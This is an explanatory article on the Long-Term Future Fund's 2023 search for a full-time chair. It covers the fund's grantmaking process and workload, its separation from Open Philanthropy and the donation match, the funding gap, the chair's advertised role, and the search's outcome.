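# The Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 search for a full-time chair

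## How did the Long-Term Future Fund work in 2023, and why was it struggling?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that made mostly small grants to reduce the risk of global catastrophes, especially from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It ran from 2017 to 2026 on money from individual donors and larger institutions. The fund grew out of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. It was also longtermist, giving great weight to the welfare of future generations. Its grants went to independent researchers, students changing careers, new organisations and occasionally podcasts. Most of the fund managers who chose the grants had other jobs, as did the chair who led the team. In October 2023 the fund advertised for its first full-time chair.

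EA Funds ran the LTFF alongside three other funds, for animal welfare, global health and development, and the infrastructure of the effective altruism movement. Caleb Parikh (2023), the project lead of EA Funds, wrote in *EA Funds organisational update* that the four funds moved more than $35 million in 2022. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's central organisations, had launched EA Funds in 2017 and spun it off in 2020, but both were still legally part of Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of charities in Britain and the United States. As the fiscal sponsor of EA Funds, EV held the money, employed the staff and carried the legal responsibility.

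When Linchuan Zhang, Caleb Parikh and Asya Bergal (2023) published the job advertisement *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair*, a reader asked whether EA Funds was about to leave EV. It was not, and Zhang, a fund manager who also handled public communications, explained that EA Funds raised its own money, set its own strategy and hired its own people. It shared payroll, accounting and legal risk with EV, and it paid EV's operations staff to send out the grants. Another reader pointed out that EV's board could presumably fire everyone at EA Funds. Zhang conceded this but was frustrated that EA Funds had most of the downsides of being in a large organisation and very few of the benefits.

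### The path of an application

Anyone could apply at any time through an online form. The chair assigned each application to one fund manager, the principal investigator, who weighed the project's likely benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average cleared a threshold. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (Zhang and Parikh, 2023) describes this scoring. The threshold rose from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022 and to 2.9 in July 2023. Managers gave rough scores, mainly to express how likely a grant was to clear the threshold, and tried to be precise only when a grant was close to it.

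Few people looked at any one application. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2023) took questions from the public in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, where Zhang said that two or three people usually evaluated each application. Oliver Habryka, a fund manager who also ran the organisation behind the web forum LessWrong, said that in the vast majority of cases one manager evaluated the application and the chair sanity-checked the evaluation. More people reviewed large or borderline grants.

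After approval, EV checked the recipient and paid the grant. Jonas Vollmer of EA Funds estimated in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime! (LTFF & EAIF only)* (2021) that this typically took another three and a half weeks, partly because payments went out in monthly batches.

### Growth in grants, and who handled them

Bergal joined the fund in June 2020, when it had five managers and three application rounds a year, and became chair in February 2021. In August 2023 she announced that she would step down. Asya Bergal (2023) gave these figures in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, from which the shares and averages follow:

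| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Share funded | 16% | 30% |
| Total granted | about $1.3 million | about $9.1 million |
| Average grant | about $38,000 | about $35,000 |

The fund was making nearly eight times as many grants as before, and they were about the same size. Monthly applications also kept increasing. The payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023.

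The staff did not grow to match. Managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week, and Bergal suspected their hours were falling. The fund asked for at least five hours, but they often worked less. Parikh was the only full-time employee of EA Funds. Five permanent managers left between June 2020 and August 2023, generally to prioritize other work. The fund filled gaps with temporary "guest" managers.

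Habryka estimated in the September question session that the LTFF made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. If a full-time year is about 1,800 hours, they had roughly three hours for each of the 878 applications, including time spent on meetings, hiring and correspondence. Habryka guessed that one team at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time staff. That is about 50 grants per person, compared with about 170 at the LTFF. The comparison is loose because Open Philanthropy's grants were far larger and Habryka had to correct the figures for its team during the discussion.

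### Bergal's diagnosis

Bergal put most of the blame on the fund's structure and a fair share on herself. The biggest change she had pushed for as chair was the switch from fixed rounds to rolling applications in June 2021. She still thought it was a good change because it brought in projects that other funders never saw. One reader of Vollmer's announcement knew of people who had turned to work they thought less valuable because no round was open when they needed one. But fixed rounds had let part-time managers plan for a short busy period. With rolling applications, each application had its own deadline, so managers whose main jobs were elsewhere needed to work steady hours for the fund all year.

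It is less clear that the switch caused the growth. *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now* (2021) reports that a single round drew 129 applications in the spring of 2021, while the fund still used rounds. That was more than double the 50 or so per round that Bergal remembered from 2020. At three rounds a year, it equals about 32 applications a month, close to the 35 a month that followed the switch. One round is weak evidence, but it suggests that demand was already rising before the switch.

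The fund's managers also had no formal boss, so nobody could count on them to work reliable hours or keep track of deadlines, and Bergal included herself in this. When a reader suggested automatic deadline reminders, Zhang replied in the September session that the fund already had them. Zhang thought that ignoring one deadline made it much easier for a manager to ignore the next.

The chair took on much of the extra work. Earlier, the chair had been a fund manager who also assigned applications. By 2023 Bergal was assigning cases, chasing deadlines and giving a second reading to every application that only one manager had seen, which was most of them. She estimated that the time she spent on a case was roughly inversely proportional to how long its evaluator had been at the fund, so each departure made more work for her. She did this alongside a job at Open Philanthropy. The managers also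 talked to each other less, and in Bergal's words the fund had gone from "lively epistemic forum" to "solitary grantmaking machine".

In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and with it the FTX Future Fund, a large new source of money for the same kinds of projects. More people turned to the LTFF for funding. Each decision also became harder because money was scarcer and mistakes mattered more, and at least one manager was overwhelmingly busy with the aftermath. The fund raised its bar, and Bergal and colleagues calculated that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022. The shortage also caused some delays, because managers held back applications that met the old bar but not the new one, hoping for more donations, or tried to pass them to other funders.

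### Slow answers

When the fund switched to rolling applications, Vollmer set a target of 21 days for most decisions and 42 days for all of them. From January 2022 to April 2023, the median response took 29 days. Bergal gave a mean of 54 days for the fund's whole history, but called that figure very unstable. The median is not terrible, but the higher mean suggests that a minority of applicants waited for months.

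In September 2023 Ryan Carey, a reader of the question session, noticed that the website still promised an answer within eight weeks. Carey suggested that if the fund could not manage the basics, donors who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy should look elsewhere. Among the staff, Zhang called the criticism very fair, but Parikh disagreed, having heard similar complaints about every comparable funder. Abraham Rowe, who had long experience of nonprofit fundraising, guessed that two months was faster than 80% of institutional funders. Nobody in the discussion had comparable figures for other funders, so the fund's relative speed remains a matter of impressions, but nobody disputed that it had missed its own stated deadlines.

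One applicant, JJ Hepburn, commented under Parikh's update that experience with EA Funds was a significant part of the decision to shut down AI Safety Support, Hepburn's organisation. Hepburn gave no details, so it is unclear whether slow responses were part of the problem. Parikh apologised and asked for feedback.

The workload also made the fund less open. Bergal had stopped requiring detailed public write-ups of grants and had let grantees opt out of public reporting. Grants the public could not see made up 11% of the funding recommended between January 2022 and April 2023. Bergal defended this as giving up some public knowledge to make more good grants. A commenter called Larks objected that it also hurt fundraising, because the fund relied on public donations and was hiding grants from its donors.

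Late in the year, an outside review by Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages and advises donors, reached much the same diagnosis. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) found that the LTFF had strong applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them. It criticised the fund's slow responses and the limited written reasoning behind its grants, and attributed both mainly to capacity that had not kept up with applications. It still recommended the fund to donors. The review was short, about ten researcher-days per organisation, and drew partly on information from the fund. Bergal saw no particular reason to think that the quality of the grants had fallen.

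### Would full-time staff have helped?

Bergal listed several possible solutions. The fund could hire more managers, hire a full-time chair, or let several senior managers share the second readings. More radically, it could go back to rounds or become a collection of independent regrantors, who each get a budget and spend it on projects they find themselves. Regranting would be easier on managers, who could opt in to the grants that excited them, but she expected it to miss good applications that now arrived through the form. She planned to work on hiring and leave any restructuring to her successor. A month later, in the September session, she said the fund should return to rounds if it could not hire more full-time staff, particularly a chair, within a few months.

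In a comment on Bergal's reflections, Rebecca Kagan, a former fund manager, supported the idea of a full-time chair and argued that the fund should also hire managers with more time and less expertise, because the shortage of time was distorting its grants. Managers with only a few hours a week, Kagan wrote, relied on personal networks and other people's impressions of applicants, so the fund could easily support people already known in effective altruism but struggled to spot promising outsiders. New organisations with large budgets or unfamiliar plans for doing good took especially long to assess, so managers tended to fund individuals instead or rely on Open Philanthropy's opinion. Kagan had left because of duties on EV's board after the FTX collapse, and did not return because of unease about moving money within existing social circles with so little supervision.

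There is some support for the claim that the fund recruited from too narrow a pool. EA Funds announced in 2021 that it had chosen new managers through a private process, with candidates found through its own networks; 66 new people applied. But part of the insularity was in who applied to the fund, and giving managers more time to read strangers' applications would not change that. From a rough look at about 200 applications, Parikh estimated in the September session that 50 to 60% of applicants had heard of the fund through the effective altruism community.

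Joel Becker, a regrantor at the funding platform Manifund, asked why managers needed so much expertise. If grants near the funding cutoff are all worth about the same, a less expert manager would do little harm by choosing the wrong ones, and the fund could hire from a far larger pool. He added that Manifund and the FTX Future Fund seemed to have found part-time grantmakers quite easily.

Bergal agreed with the first point in theory. In her experience, though, weaker evaluators sometimes wanted to reject an excellent project or missed what made a project harmful, and she couldn't tell from their summaries when this had happened. So she read the whole application herself, and the queue grew. Parikh disputed Becker's premise that the differences near the line are small, because grants that look marginal to one manager can look actively harmful to a more experienced one. On Manifund, Bergal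 replied that regrantors choose when to work and what to look at, while LTFF managers had to work regular hours on whatever came in. Adam Gleave had left the LTFF and was happy to regrant at Manifund.

Becker then proposed that junior managers learn to spot downside risks, and that a senior colleague check only the grants they rated as risky. The charity SoGive had tried something similar, and one of its staff reported that seniors rarely wanted to revive an application that a junior had rejected. Parikh doubted that this would scale, since SoGive had dealt with about 26 applicants and the LTFF with around a thousand. Still, Parikh favoured creating junior posts if the fund could also add people to manage them.

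Bergal's case against cheaper hires is persuasive for the fund as it was, because the part-time chair had no time to train or check anyone, but much weaker for a fund with a full-time chair. Kagan's proposal to use less expert managers made sense only once the fund had a full-time chair, and Parikh did not expect the search for one to be easy. In the August update, Parikh noted that few people in the field had any grantmaking experience, that the good candidates had other valuable work to do, and that some feared a job so closely tied to effective altruism would limit their careers.

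## Why did the fund separate from Open Philanthropy, and how large was its funding gap?

The LTFF had several ties to Open Philanthropy. Bergal joined Open Philanthropy in April 2021, two months after becoming the fund's chair. Max Daniel, who chaired its sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), joined the same team in November 2022. Both volunteered for EA Funds. Claire Zabel, who supervised them at Open Philanthropy, also sat on the board of EV's British charity, which housed both funds. She regularly met Parikh to hear updates and advise on strategy and day-to-day questions.

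In the year before August 2023, Open Philanthropy paid the entire operations budget of EA Funds, which Parikh put at about $700,000 a year. It also paid for grants. *Effective Altruism Funds* (2022), a record from Good Ventures, the foundation whose grants Open Philanthropy recommends, lists $7.8 million over two years for the LTFF and the EAIF. Open Philanthropy later added $4.9 million for the EAIF alone. In 2023 it recommended $3.15 million, apparently in February, and $3.37 million in May, both partly for operations.

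Most of the LTFF's money nonetheless came from other donors. Open Philanthropy provided 40% of it in 2022 according to the fund's later fundraising appeal, or about 45% according to Bergal and colleagues. Its share of the EAIF's money was 84%. Parikh added that the grants carried minimal restrictions and that Open Philanthropy as an organisation saw little of what the funds did, although Bergal and Daniel saw a great deal.

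### Reasons for separating

On 2 August 2023, Parikh announced that the two organisations would loosen these ties. The end of the FTX Future Fund had made both more eager for a grantmaker that was visibly independent of Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's staff had proposed the first steps earlier that year. There were other new funders, such as Manifund and Lightspeed Grants, but *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* notes that they had short track records.

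Parikh hoped that an independent EA Funds would bring more perspectives into the field and make small projects less reliant on a single funder. People might also be more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy if it no longer backed their other likely source of money. EA Funds could pursue work that Open Philanthropy thought less promising, and a mistake by one organisation would be less likely to hurt the other. Open Philanthropy shared this last concern and wanted fewer entanglements partly to limit the risk to its reputation.

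Some of the dependence on Open Philanthropy came from the fund managers' own habit of deference, which new job titles alone would not change. Parikh had talked to several managers who thought the funds should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than Parikh or the Open Philanthropy employee evaluating EA Funds considered necessary.

Parikh announced three changes:

- Daniel stepped down as chair of the EAIF that day, and Bergal planned to leave the LTFF chair in October. EA Funds was unlikely to let anyone chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy again, though Parikh made no firm commitment. Daniel Eth, a guest manager at the LTFF, pointed out that the plan did not stop Open Philanthropy employees from serving as ordinary fund managers.
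- A donation match replaced Open Philanthropy's fixed grants. For six months it would add $2 for every $1 that others gave to either fund, up to $3.5 million per fund.
- Parikh would meet a different EV board member, one who did not work at Open Philanthropy.

Parikh conceded that the separation had drawbacks. EA Funds had spent perhaps 100 times as long evaluating and prioritising grants as it had on fundraising, and would now have to spend much more time raising money. It would probably have to reject promising projects that met other funders' standards. It would also have to replace two chairs when good grantmakers were hard to hire.

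### What the match was worth

Under the match, Open Philanthropy could pay the two funds at most $7 million in total, slightly more than the $6.5 million it had recommended for EA Funds earlier in 2023, but the money now depended on whether other people gave.

Zabel wrote in Parikh's update that the match "should not necessarily be interpreted as a strong endorsement" of the funds. It was meant to amplify the judgement of donors outside Open Philanthropy who had looked at the funds and liked them. In Open Philanthropy's experience, the funds had reasonable processes and often supported valuable projects it had not come across itself. But it also wanted to save money for the projects it thought best, so the separation was partly a withdrawal of support, though it also gave the funds independence.

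Open Philanthropy attached conditions to the match. It would not match donations from the very largest donors, because Zabel did not want the funds to replace one dominant supporter with another. The funds also had to keep operating broadly as they had in the past. This requirement conflicted somewhat with the aim of independence, since a fund that changed course sharply could have lost the match.

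In *Long-Term Future Fund*, a fundraising page on Manifund, Zhang warned that Open Philanthropy's two-for-one match could do much less good than the ratio implied. Zhang was reasonably confident that Open Philanthropy would not give the LTFF the matching money without the donations, but the money came out of its budget for longtermist grants and would probably have gone to similar work anyway. If a dollar spent on that work does half as much good as a dollar at the LTFF, the $2 match adds only $1 of value, and a $1 donation is worth $2 in all. If that work is 90% as good, the donation is worth only $1.20.

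The match did solve one problem with fixed grants. Under the old arrangement, an extra dollar from the public could lead Open Philanthropy to give a dollar less, so the donor would in effect have funded Open Philanthropy's other projects.

### The size of the gap

Parikh estimated that the LTFF could give $1 million a month to projects above its funding bar. It had spent about that much each month from March to May 2023, and by 3 July its reserves were just under $1 million, enough for about one more month. On recent trends, donors would give about $120,000 a month. The match would raise this to $360,000, leaving a shortfall of $640,000 a month, or $3.84 million over six months. Because the match would add two dollars for every extra dollar donated, Parikh calculated that another $1.27 million in donations would cover the shortfall.

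This last step left out the cap on the match. The $720,000 Parikh already expected plus the extra $1.27 million is about $2 million in donations, which would require about $4 million in matching, but Open Philanthropy had offered at most $3.5 million. To reach $6 million, the fund therefore needed $2.5 million from donors, about $1.8 million more than Parikh expected. The cap did not affect the EAIF's estimate, because its target required only $3.2 million in matching.

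In the fund's public appeal, *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (29 August 2023), Parikh and Zhang took the cap into account and added $200,000 for the LTFF's share of operating costs. The middle column below applies the cap to Parikh's original figures.

| LTFF, six months | Parikh, 2 August | With the cap applied | Parikh and Zhang, 29 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending target | $6.0 million | $6.0 million | $6.2 million |
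| Open Philanthropy's match | $4.0 million | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Needed from donors | $2.0 million | $2.5 million | $2.7 million |
| Of which beyond expected donations | $1.27 million | $1.78 million | about $2 million |

All of these figures depend on the spending target, which reflects a judgement about how good a project must be to get funding. Bergal had used the money available across the field to estimate where that bar should be after November 2022. A higher bar would shrink the gap because fewer projects would qualify, but good projects would still go unfunded.

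The managers differed on how valuable the full amount would be, and the case for the first few million dollars was stronger than the case for the whole target. Habryka thought the next $1.3 million, including the match, would pay for some of the best grants the fund had been able to make during Habryka's time there. Many participants in SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, had applied for money to continue their research and could not wait long for an answer. But Habryka was unsure about the value of anything beyond about $2 million, and avoided fundraising for the fund publicly because of reservations about its future. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, wanted to fund between a third and a half of a batch of AI safety applications and thought the fund could use another $2 million to $3 million.

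Robert Van Buskirk, a volunteer organiser, suggested that the fund stretch its money by asking good applicants to propose a version of their project at a third of the cost. Parikh replied that the fund already adjusted budgets, but worried that applicants would accept bad deals because they felt unable to refuse a funder. Van Buskirk would still have preferred getting 30% of a budget to being rejected.

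### What donors gave

By 13 September the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million in cash and firm pledges, and the match brought the total to $3.3 million. This would cover about $550,000 a month, just over half the target. Zhang judged that the fund was no longer very short of money for the next six months, though it could still make good use of more.

Evan Hubinger, a former manager of the fund, gave it most of what was left in a regranting budget at Manifund. Hubinger's main reservation was that giving the money to an established grantmaker somewhat defeated the purpose of regranting.

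The fund raised its bar for grants several times because it was running short of cash, and the bar was highest around September. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, report that new donations let the fund lower the bar to roughly its early 2023 level. On 21 December Zhang announced that donors had used up the LTFF's match. That took at least $1.75 million in donations, so the fund had raised at least $5.25 million including the match.

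The fund did not spend at the rate it had hoped for. From May 2023 to March 2024, the managers recommended $6.29 million in grants over 11 months, an average of about $570,000 a month, which is close to what Zhang had thought in September that the fund could afford. Money may not have been the only limit, because the fund was also short of managers' time, and much of the match may have arrived late.

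The EAIF did worse, having drawn only $1.3 million of its match by 21 December. In January Tom Barnes, one of its managers, appealed for donations before the offer expired on 2 February. *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund March 2024* (2024) reports that Open Philanthropy matched about $1 million of donations, which implies a payment of about $2 million out of a possible $3.5 million. The EAIF had relied on Open Philanthropy far more than the LTFF had, and six months was not long enough to raise what it needed from other donors.

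In December 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended two more grants to EA Funds, together worth $5,026,513. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* (2023) and Open Philanthropy's grant page say the grants were for operating expenses and regranting through the two funds, and do not mention the match. The grants probably paid for most of the match. By 21 December the two funds had earned $4.8 million in matching, which would leave about $230,000 for operations. Open Philanthropy also dates its previous support to May 2023, so it does not seem to have paid the match separately in the autumn. These figures do not add up exactly, because the EAIF's match stayed open until February and grew by several hundred thousand dollars.

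### How far the separation went

The LTFF came to see its independence as a reason for donors to support it. In *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, Linchuan Zhang (2024) argued that the fund could take up work that other funders had dropped for reasons unrelated to the work's value, and that it tolerated more risk of bad publicity than they did. When a reader asked for examples, Habryka offered guesses at grants that the LTFF would consider but that Open Philanthropy probably could not make with Good Ventures' money. They included campaigns to pause AI development, a right-leaning AI think tank, research on whether digital minds could be sentient, and Manifold Markets, a forecasting platform.

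The list shows a real difference between the funders, but it is weak evidence that the separation caused that difference. The LTFF had given Manifold Markets $200,000 in February 2022, when an Open Philanthropy employee chaired the fund, and Open Philanthropy provided at least 40% of the fund's money that year. The fund's managers evidently had considerable freedom already. The separation mattered more for who led the fund and for what would happen if Open Philanthropy lost interest in it.

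In April 2025, Parikh and two leaders of CEA announced that EA Funds would merge into CEA. By then Open Philanthropy no longer funded EA Funds' grantmaking, and the three did not expect that to change. It still funded operations, which the LTFF relied on to get its grants paid. Open Philanthropy's *EA Funds Operating Expenses 2025* (2025) records two grants totalling $602,000, mainly for the salaries of staff who handled operations and the logistics of grants. In August 2023, Parikh had considered raising money for operations separately or charging the cost to the individual funds, and that month's appeal had asked LTFF donors to cover a share.

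## What did the fund want from a full-time chair?

Zhang, Parikh and Bergal published the advertisement for Bergal's successor on 5 October 2023, the month she was due to leave. They began with the fund's strengths, including its open application form and its value as an alternative to Open Philanthropy, then gave about as much space to its weaknesses.

They called the first weakness "significant strategic confusion". The fund's managers were unsure or disagreed about five questions:

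- Was the fund really longtermist, or mainly concerned with catastrophes in the near and medium term?
- Should it focus more on AI, or also fund work on other dangers such as engineered pandemics?
- Should it be more willing to act directly against the interests of the big AI companies?
- How good were independent research and training for individuals, compared with established organisations and programmes?
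- How much did good forecasting matter, compared with work that reduces existential risk directly?

Some of these disagreements had surfaced in the September question session. Eth thought the fund had made too many grants related to biology and had not put AI first often enough. Parikh replied that most of those grants dated from before the FTX collapse, when money was easier to find, but Eth still tended to score such projects lower than other managers did. One reader, Greg Colbourn, urged the fund to back campaigns for a global moratorium on advanced AI. Chan was interested in work that would buy time for safety research, but Parikh was unsure whether such work would help or harm. Parikh worried, among other things, about an "overhang", in which computing power builds up during a pause and AI advances abruptly when the pause ends. Since one manager usually evaluated each application, an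 applicant's chances could depend on which manager received it.

The fund's other weaknesses were more practical. It replied slowly, relied on part-time managers, gave grantees little feedback or help beyond money, and had little contact with donors. Zhang had said in September that until recently the fund did not even offer to talk to its largest donors, and in some cases did not know who they were. Zhang saw one advantage in this, because nobody could press the managers to please donors whose wishes they did not know. But the lack of contact was a problem now that the fund depended on donations.

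### The job

The fund wanted a chair who would set its direction and change staff or processes that no longer served that direction. The chair would also raise money, which included being open with donors about how the fund worked. As a manager, the chair would speak for the fund, settle disputes between fund managers, operations staff and EV, and guard against anyone abusing their power over grants. The chair would also evaluate grants and make sure the other fund managers did so quickly and well.

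An appendix described a hypothetical typical day, with the caveat that it assumed a more competent fund than the one that existed. At 11 a.m. the chair picks up a complicated AI safety proposal. The applicant wrote three days ago that the decision had become urgent, but the manager responsible is on holiday. In 40 minutes, the chair reads that manager's notes and some of the applicant's published work, gives the proposal a tentative score and puts it to a vote. The chair then spends 20 minutes working out how to stop urgent cases from being missed again.

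At 10.30 that night the chair takes a call from a donor in Eastern Europe who wants to give money only for AI governance. The chair explains that this restriction would achieve little, because the fund could respond by spending less of its general money on governance. A system to prevent this would be more trouble than it was worth. The donor then considers giving directly to a governance organisation.

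In the imagined day, the chair works about eight hours and spends less than two and a half of them on particular grants. The chair also spends two hours on a proposed new evaluation method, without reaching a conclusion, and an hour on a whistleblower's complaint about a grantee. Bergal had been doing a different job, spending much of her time on second readings of applications.

### The ideal chair

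In the September session, Zhang had said that the ideal candidate's most valuable quality would be deep technical knowledge, especially of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The fund made more grants in alignment than in any other technical field. Zhang thought, without having studied the question, that new sciences do best when their funders are good at the science themselves, even if they are not the very top researchers. Zhang wanted "second-raters" who could quickly grasp what was going on across the field, so that mediocre scientists or people with no technical background would not in effect set the research agenda.

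Zhang ranked reliability second, because a slow chair holds everyone up. Zhang attributed some of the fund's past problems to Bergal's uncertainty about whether her work for the fund did more good than her job at Open Philanthropy. This puzzled Zhang, who thought Bergal's fifth weekly hour at the LTFF should be worth more than her fortieth at Open Philanthropy, given the relative sizes of the two organisations. Good general judgement came third. Zhang ranked integrity lower, but only because most people with the first three qualities would probably have enough of it.

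Zhang was by then spending about 95% of working hours on EA Funds but ruled out becoming chair, mainly over reliability. Zhang cited health, among other reasons, and a track record that fell short of what the fund deserved. Zhang also doubted having enough technical depth.

The advertisement described much the same person but had a less strict requirement for scientific knowledge. A "fairly deep understanding" of alignment or another emerging field was enough, for example from three years of research. Candidates should also have led a significant project, be comfortable asking for money and have a reputation for sound judgement. People who dreaded meetings or hated disappointing others were likely to be a poor fit. Grantmaking experience was desirable but not essential.

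In its advertisement, the fund also listed skill in managing people as desirable rather than required, explaining that fund managers were relatively independent and usually had other jobs. This is odd, because their independence was part of what the chair had to fix. Bergal had traced many of the delays to managers who had no boss. The fund may have had little choice, since few people have both a background in alignment research and a record of managing others.

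### Pay and selection

The salary was $120,000 to $240,000, with the higher end for people who lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, had many years of relevant experience or had deep technical expertise. The fund strongly preferred someone full-time in the Bay Area, but would seriously consider remote candidates and people who could work at least 20 hours a week.

Applicants had until 23 October to fill in a form that took about an hour. The fund planned to interview about 30 of them and give them paid trial tasks. It might then offer someone a three-month trial as chair, followed by a permanent job if they did at least as well as expected. The trial would limit the damage from a bad choice, though it may have put off people who would have had to leave a secure job.

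The chair would make the fund's final decisions. According to a line that appears only in the LessWrong version of the advertisement, the chair would by default report to the project lead of EA Funds. Parikh held that role and was also one of the LTFF's fund managers, so the new chair would have led a team that included their own boss.

In 2023 the fund was willing to pay considerably more for the right person than a later advertisement offered, but it was more particular about where they lived. The later advertisement, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Head of the Long-Term Future Fund*, was for a fully remote job with a package of $157,435 in the United States, or $186,665 for an exceptional candidate hired as a director.

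### What a good chair was worth

Zhang thought that a well-run fund with a good chair could reliably give away $5 million to $15 million a year. The chair could be responsible for $500,000 to $5 million of value a year, or about 2 to 20 times the top salary, through better decisions and new donors who would not otherwise have given. Zhang offered no calculation, so the range is best read as an informed guess.

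The case for hiring does not depend much on the exact figure. If the fund gives away $10 million a year and the chair costs $240,000, the chair only has to make the grants 2.4% more valuable to cover the salary. If the fund gives away $5 million, the required improvement is 4.8%. The top of Zhang's range, $5 million, is much harder to reach because it is a third of even the largest budget Zhang had in mind.

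But the salary does not account for the research that an experienced alignment researcher would have to give up to become chair. That research might be worth as much. Zhang also did not specify what a good chair was being compared with. A good chair would add far more over having nobody in charge than over the next-best candidate.

The LTFF's sister fund for animal welfare later grew from about $3 million to $10 million in a single year under full-time leadership, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, an announcement from August 2026, mainly credits Karolina Sarek, who took on the role full-time and hired a strong team. This is only one case, EA Funds was using it to support further hiring, and some of the extra $7 million might have gone to similar charities anyway. Still, it suggests that a full-time leader can make a large difference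 to fundraising, which the LTFF had neglected.

The baseline for Zhang's range of annual grants was uncertain. The advertisement gave the 2022 total as "over $10M" in its summary and later as $12 million for more than 250 projects. The payout report by Bergal and colleagues gives $12.16 million for 327 grants, but that covers the sixteen months from January 2022 to April 2023. Subtracting about $1 million each for March and April 2023 leaves about $10.2 million for the first fourteen months, so the 2022 total was probably between $9 million and $10 million. The advertisement's $12 million seems to be the payout for all sixteen months, paired with the number of grants made in 2022.

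The mistake makes the top of Zhang's range, $15 million, look closer than it was. To give away that much, the fund would have had to grow by more than half from $9.5 million, rather than by a quarter from $12 million. It shrank instead. Zhang and colleagues later reported that it paid out $5.36 million in the eleven months to March 2024.

### Objections from readers

One commenter asked why the chair should live in the Bay Area, and worried that this would keep funding concentrated there just as EA Funds was separating from Open Philanthropy. Parikh replied that the other full-time members of EA Funds and many of the fund managers worked in Berkeley and found working in person very useful. The area also had more of the fund's grantees than any similar-sized place, though nowhere near a majority. Parikh travelled regularly to Britain and Boston, which might help, but had no great solution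 to the problem.

Zhang added that longtermists were probably doing too little fundraising in the Bay Area, though this was still a theory. Nearly all of Zhang's own calls with donors had been online, and Zhang would not want a chair to move there just to raise money until the approach had been shown to work. The stronger argument for a chair based there was therefore the convenience of working together. But a chair from the same local circle would have done little to widen the managers' personal networks, which Kagan had complained they already relied on.

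Another reader, tlevin, objected to a warning that people below the 30th percentile for conscientiousness might be a poor fit. Conscientiousness is the "Big Five" personality trait that covers being organised and dependable. tlevin thought that scores on the popular tests depend heavily on whom people compare themselves with. tlevin had scored in the third percentile despite holding a grantmaking job and running retreats for 50 people, mainly because of being a minute or two late to meetings.

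Zhang agreed about the tests and explained that the warning described one of Zhang's own failings, since Zhang had been late to two meetings that day. Parikh wanted to keep the warning. Parikh conceded that good candidates sometimes rule themselves out for small reasons, but said a vague or very low bar would mislead applicants about their chances. The percentile added little anyway, because the advertisement already asked for people others considered reliable, and a trial would test this better than a questionnaire.

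The longest discussion was about EV's authority over EA Funds. Zhang compared EA Funds to Wing, a small company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In Zhang's comparison, Wing's twentieth employee should not expect life at a big company, and the new chair should likewise feel like the second or third employee of EA Funds rather than the two-hundredth of EV. EA Funds chose its own offices and set its own pay below executive level, though Zhang thought EV had to review the pay. EV's lawyers reviewed all of Zhang's major posts for EA Funds.

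Larks, who had brought up the board's power to fire everyone, added that the board had at least once been able to veto grants. Zhang was unsure how much a power matters if nobody uses it. The arrangement was hard on staff, because EV could dismiss them but did not fund them, though donors might value having a board to complain to if something went wrong. JP Addison, another commenter, knew of no case in which the board had fired a project's ordinary employee, though it had fired a chief executive. Addison thought a board should behave this way.

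Later that month Larks gave another example, saying that the board had apparently banned Giving What We Can, also an EV project, from advertising. In fact, the board had told the organisation only to pause its year-end campaigns, around the time of the FTX collapse, as part of EV's legal response. Even so, this shows that the board could intervene in fundraising, which Zhang had put first among the things EA Funds did for itself. The formal position also supported Larks's view. According to the accounts of EV's British charity for the year to June 2023, trustees consult project directors about strategy but make the decisions themselves (EV UK, 2023).

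Zhang's account fits ordinary times better than Larks's, which fits a crisis. A parent organisation can also limit a fund without overruling anyone. In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), written after EA Funds had joined CEA, Parikh described gradually starting to choose which grants to consider based on what CEA could handle.

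## What came of the search?

The fund did not hire a chair. On 17 November 2023, more than three weeks after the original deadline, Zhang wrote that many candidates had already moved to the next step. She gave anyone else until the end of the day to apply. By 21 November the fund had evaluated its first batch of applications. The search was still open, and Zhang invited late applicants to get in touch, but the fund would not commit to reading what they sent.

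The next public news came in the payout report for May 2023 to March 2024. Zhang and colleagues called the advertisement "mostly a historical curiosity", since the fund no longer looked at new applications, and described Parikh as interim chair. EA Funds does not seem to have said publicly how many people applied, whether anyone did the three-month trial or received an offer, or why the post stayed empty. It is therefore unclear whether the fund turned candidates down or they withdrew. Parikh had warned before the search that experienced grantmakers were scarce and had other valuable work, and the fund's shortage of money that autumn may also have put people off, but these explanations are guesses.

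### The fund under an interim chair

Parikh was still leading the LTFF when it closed in August 2026, almost three years after Bergal was due to leave. The table compares the first eleven months after April 2023, about half of them under Parikh, with the period covered by the previous payout report.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 16 months | 11 months |
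| Total paid | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Grants per month | about 20 | about 13 |
| Average grant | about $37,000 | about $38,000 |
| Acceptance rate | 37.4% | 19.3% |

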